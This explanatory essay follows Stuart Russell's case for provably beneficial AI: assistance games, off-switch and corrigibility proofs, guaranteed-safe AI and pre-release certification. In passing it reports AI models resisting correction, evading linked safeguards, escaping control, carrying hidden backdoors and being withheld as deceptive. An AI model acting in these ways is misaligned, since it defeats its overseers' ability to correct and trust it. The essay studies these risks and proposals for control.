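Researchers usually allow for human error by assuming that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that people's errors are systematic. For example, people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they change their choices when the same options are described differently. Behaviour alone does not reveal which errors someone is making. A machine could explain the same choices by supposing that the person is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

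In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved a version of the off-switch result for people with limited reasoning. When the person is not fully rational, the machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. A single best guess, such as an ordinary neural network produces, is not enough. They also found that someone forced to choose between two options she cannot compare may choose differently the next time, and the machine will infer that she is irrational. It then has less reason to defer to her, so the machine should allow for people who have no preference either way.

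The basic game also has only one person. If two people want incompatible things, the machine needs a rule for weighing their preferences, which the theorem does not supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that optimising combined preferences is computationally intractable and gives people a reason to misreport what they want.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" questions whether preferences are the right target even for one person, because people form preferences from reasons and values, change them over time and hold different ones in different settings. It proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people the system affects negotiate those standards. Much of the mathematics could still apply. If U measures how well an action meets the standard, a machine that is unsure of U still gains by deferring to someone who can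 judge it. But U would still be a single number, which poorly represents values that people cannot weigh against one another.

### From theory to working assistants

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy versions with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In their game, a player builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake.

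A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. One part of its neural network predicts the goal and another predicts what the person will do next. It then uses both predictions to plan ahead, much as AlphaZero plans its moves in Go and chess.

A simulated player needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which placed about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper placed about 3% and saved the player four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero worked out the correct height and removed the other excess blocks.

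This is good evidence that uncertainty about a goal can make an assistant more useful, but weaker evidence about control. The researchers gave the players a plan, so the players knew exactly what they wanted, and the game had no off switch. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but note that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

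*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives the first computationally efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for a person and an assistant who play the same game many times while the person's preferences change. Over enough rounds, the players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP and NP, two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. However, the guarantee requires the person to follow a learning method too, and the assistant to see the reward after every round, which a real assistant often could not do.

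In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified games in which one human action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure of B. When the person puts a block at the side, ordinary inference raises the probability of A from 20% to only 33%, so the robot goes on to build B, and the person can do nothing at that point to prevent it.

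In their method, the robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have given the clearer signal by putting the block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A. They call this robot corrigible because the person can redirect it regardless of its initial beliefs. Corrigibility in this sense is different from accepting shutdown.

### Deference without uncertainty

All these machines defer because they are trying to satisfy a person's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting a machine to try to do this is itself a difficult open problem and proposes a way to modify any goal so that the machine accepts correction.

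Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the person's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. Such a machine waits even if it is certain that the action is worth +10, however often the person makes mistakes. This removes the problem Yudkowsky raised, that deference runs out, but it also means that the toddler's car would wait for the toddler's decision. Nayebi proved that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. To prove that people benefit as well, he had to assume that the person always switches the machine off when its action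 would do more harm than good.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets out a similar order of priorities in ordinary language. Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other aims, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Unlike Russell's reason, this one would still apply to a model that was certain of what people want. But Anthropic relies on training to instil the priority. Nayebi had already objected to training methods of this kind, including Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, because they combine all the norms into one learned score and so cannot guarantee that obedience will take priority when norms conflict.

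### What "provably" covers

Russell calls AI *provably beneficial* if a theorem shows, under stated assumptions, that people can expect to be better off with it. The off-switch theorem is a small example. It assumes that the machine is trying to maximize the person's utility, that the person judges correctly and knows what the machine knows, and that asking the person does not itself reduce that utility. Under these assumptions, deferring to the person has the highest expected value. The machine calculates that value from its own probabilities, and the theorem does not show that those probabilities are sensible.

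It also doesn't show that any particular program meets the assumptions. AssistanceZero learned to play by trial and error, and the evidence for it comes from experiments. Nayebi proved bounds on how often his machine would fail if it learned its five scores imperfectly, but someone would still have to establish how large the learning errors were. He also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system that an attacker has modified will ever resist correction. An auditor can efficiently check whether the system will resist within a limited number of steps, with a small chance of error.

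## Proof of safety before release, and how the lecture was received

Russell also argued in the lecture that AI systems should be *well-founded*, as well as being uncertain about what people want. In a well-founded system, the designers rigorously understand every component and how the components interact. He said governments should bar a system from release until its developer has shown that it is safe. One reason to require this is that the off-switch theorem protects people only if someone can show that a real program meets its assumptions.

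### Well-founded design

For most of the field's history, engineers built AI in roughly this way. As Russell told the Senate, they broke intelligence into parts, worked out the mathematics of each part and combined them, and they could usually predict whether a design change would help. He compared this with aeronautics, electronics and nuclear engineering. NET-VISA, a system from his own research, looks for nuclear explosions in data from seismic stations. A seismologist can separately check its probability models for how often seismic events occur, how long their waves take to arrive and how often a station misses an event.

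In deep learning, by contrast, training makes quintillions of small adjustments to a network with billions or trillions of parameters. Even with access to all the parameters, nobody can explain how most of them produce the network's behaviour.

Good test results do not prove that a system is safe. Russell's research group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player by using an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Other researchers showed that a company training a network for a customer can hide a backdoor in it that the customer cannot detect and that lets the company produce any output it wants. Human feedback made ChatGPT less likely to help with bioweapons or suicide, but did not eliminate such answers.

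Two weeks before the lecture, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Russell objected that Microsoft and OpenAI had already released GPT-4 around the world, although nobody knew how it worked or whether it had goals of its own. His objection holds even if the researchers were wrong about GPT-4, because a company that thinks its product may be the beginning of general-purpose AI has a strong reason to find out how it works before selling it.

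He also pointed out that governments had already accepted the principle. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and more than 40 governments have endorsed them. They require AI systems to work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse. But the principles are not binding, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Russell asked the senators for basic safety requirements, enforced by removing offending systems from the market.

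Nuclear power and aviation already have rules of this kind. The burden of proof is on the operator of a reactor or the maker of an aircraft, who has to convince a regulator that it is safe before anyone uses it. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question-and-answer session, Russell said that Boeing had bypassed certification to rush out the 737 Max, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. But the US Federal Aviation Administration did certify the aircraft, after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. The case is also a warning against letting companies, in effect, certify their own products.

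### The $13.5 quadrillion incentive

Russell's estimate of the value of general-purpose AI helps explain why companies are reluctant to wait. He calculates that it would raise world output from about $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year, an increase of $674 trillion. Economists value a permanent income by dividing it by a discount rate, which measures how much less money is worth for each year one has to wait for it. At a rate of 5%, the increase is worth $674 trillion ÷ 0.05, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

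The calculation assumes that the extra income begins immediately and never ends. If it began in 20 years, it would be worth about $5 quadrillion today. Most of the benefit would also go to people who use AI, not to the companies that build it. Even so, a 10% chance of collecting 1% of the full sum is worth $13.5 trillion. By comparison, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) gives a forecast that investment in AI will reach £3 trillion by 2028.

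The same figures can also support delay. Postponing the gains by a year costs about $640 trillion, or just under 5% of their value. Suppose the chance of losing everything is 25%, the figure that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for the chance of catastrophic harm. A year's delay is then worth the cost if researchers use it to reduce that chance to about 21%, even counting only lost income and not deaths.

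However, no company can make this trade alone, because it would bear the cost while its competitors carried on and the risk stayed much the same. As Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell said that investors would fire a chief executive who held back a system until someone had solved the control problem, "and no good would come of it." This is why he looks to governments.

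### Can anyone prove that general-purpose AI is safe?

A regulator would first have to define "safe". Russell conceded in January 2026 that this is easy for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unintentionally, and hard for a system with countless uses. He therefore proposes *behavioural red lines*, specific things that no AI system may do. Stellar Moments lists self-replication, advising on bioweapons and impersonating human beings. Self-replication is the easiest to define, because a computer can record whether a program has started a copy of itself. Advice on bioweapons is harder, because an answer about growing bacteria that is harmless when given to a student may be useful to a terrorist.

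The permitted risk would depend on the harm. Russell suggested that people might accept an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but that the limit for human extinction should be about one in 100 million per year. He told Whitworth that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Given his limits of one in 100 million to one in a billion, this corresponds to a risk of about 0.1% per year, or 10% over a century. If the 10% risk were spread over a decade instead, the gap would be about ten times larger.

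Testing alone cannot show that a risk is this low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 million years, testers would need about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Engineers avoid this problem by reasoning about components. If a disaster happens only when two independent safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing that year, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 million. But this calculation holds only if the safeguards are independent, and an intelligent machine trying to get past both could make them fail together.

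Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), with Russell among the authors, set out what a proof would need in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the chance that it does not.

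This is more flexible than Russell's demand in the lecture, because parts of the AI system can remain opaque. For example, a neural network that nobody understands could propose settings for an electricity grid, and a verifier could reject any proposal it could not prove safe.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about a mathematical model, while the danger is in the physical world. Nobody has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or the data about human bodies that such a model would need. A world model can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possibilities, but the proof still fails if the truth lies outside that range, so a misspecified model is a problem for the verifier as well as for the machine. The approach looks promising for narrow tasks with good models, such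 as running a power grid, but much less so for an assistant that will discuss any subject with anyone.

Ordinary engineering standards may arrive sooner than proofs of safety. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, Ladkin (2024), a specialist in system safety, responded to news of a talk Russell had given in Paris. He expected technical standards backed by law to constrain AI in safety-related systems, as they do other digital technology. But he thought the first international report on the subject, published in January 2024, used a model of AI components that did not match real AI-assisted control systems. Only one or two of the people he knew in the standards effort had worked with AI before the effort began.

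Companies object that they do not know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments should not impose one. According to Stellar Moments, Russell answered that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations", medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. He compared the companies to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds sometimes eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders tell the regulator they cannot guarantee anything because they do not know how the birds work.

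This is a good answer to who should bear the burden of proof, but it does not make the requirement achievable. A strict version would keep today's largest models off the market until someone found a better way to build or check them. Russell seems willing to accept this. He suggested that training a black box with 10 trillion parameters may not be a feasible way to build systems with the guarantees people need.

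He has also proposed enforcing the requirement in hardware. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easier, so a chip could refuse to run any program that did not come with a valid proof of safety. Software is easy to copy and publish anonymously, whereas governments can inspect the enormous factories needed to make advanced chips. However, nobody can yet supply a proof of safety for a large language model.

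### The pause letter and the response to the lecture

Public debate in the weeks around the lecture centred on an open letter of 22 March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell signed it. CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023) summarises his *Guardian* article of 2 April, three days before the lecture, which explained why researchers had signed and argued that governments must step in if technology companies refuse to see the risks. In the World Economic Forum's *Understanding AI Development*, he said the letter was a response to regulation moving more slowly than technology, not a ban on AI research.

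Critics of the letter disagreed with one another. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models wrote that the letter concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected present ones, such as the exploitation of workers. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for far too little. LeCun and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng opposed a pause on research and favored regulating products instead.

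On this last point, the lecture's demand is closer to the critics' position than the letter's is. The letter called for a six-month pause in training, after which the laboratories could continue, but they did not pause. In the lecture, Russell demanded that companies meet a condition before release, and he set no date. A company could release its system as soon as it met the condition, but waiting six months would not bring it any closer to meeting it.

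The lecture drew little published response. The university produced most of the coverage, including the Berkeley News report of 7 April. CITRIS's *Research Exchange lectures explore the future of AI*, a roundup of the series, has two sentences on the lecture, which mention Russell's call to rethink how companies develop AI and how nations regulate it. (The roundup also names the roboticist Sergey Levine, not Alison Gopnik, as the speaker on 12 April.) New Savanna published transcripts without commentary, and readers left no comments. Russell's best-known critics, such as Mitchell, LeCun and Yudkowsky, were responding to his book, articles or online posts, not the lecture.

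### Certification instead of a slower race

Russell repeated the demand more bluntly in the following years. By September 2023, he was complaining that the industry had delayed regulation for so long that officials were "running around like headless chickens", as Taylor reported in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (2023).

In October 2025 Russell joined about 800 people in signing a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely. He did not regard this as a ban in the usual sense, because it would end once developers met the safety condition. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but according to Whitworth they did not sign this one. Russell also told Whitworth that language models might have "reached pretty much the plateau". The models kept improving quickly,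 and in his 2026 conversation with Nils Gilman he said that newer reasoning models have no formal limits in principle.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that governments were allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) also reports that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but that none can do so alone. Russell told NDTV that one of them had said the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate AI.

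Russell added a second, earlier deadline in his conversation with Gilman. It arrives when the time left before machines can escape control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He said that most of the people he talks to think this point has already passed. Gardels takes him to mean that AI has also crossed the later threshold, but in the passages Gardels quotes, Russell speaks of losing control as still to come.

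In June 2026 Russell called for a licensing system that would require companies to meet minimum safety standards before they build and release frontier systems, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026). This went further than the lecture, which demanded proof of safety before release.

Amodei proposed a different plan that September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He compared it to the safety car in Formula One, which slows all the drivers without stopping the race. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, leading developers in democratic countries would share safety standards, and governments would try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

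Russell rejected the comparison. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his reply in *The Guardian*, quotes him as saying that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if this takes more than a year. He compared the alternative to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to finish the tests in time. He acknowledged, though, that Amodei also wanted models above a given capability level to have safety certificates. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears, and is about whether slowing down is useful without a fixed condition for release.

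In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Government certification would address this concern better than an agreement among companies, if the certifiers were independent.

OpenAI soon scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The decision shows that a company can hold back a model when its tests find a problem. But OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself, and passing such tests would not have proved the model safe.

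In the same interview, Russell said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regretted it because people think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable. He again preferred mandatory government certification to Anthropic's plan to slow down.

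The regret was new, but he had already objected to the word at Berkeley, arguing that machines would always be uncertain about people's preferences. If so, a certificate could not guarantee that a machine has the right values, only that it has more limited properties, such as staying within the red lines and letting people correct it. In November 2026, he still favoured machines that remain uncertain about their goals, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). But he also called for a universal shutdown mechanism with a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher or disable. Such a mechanism would be needed for machines that do not defer to people on their own.

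By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Russell's demand because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
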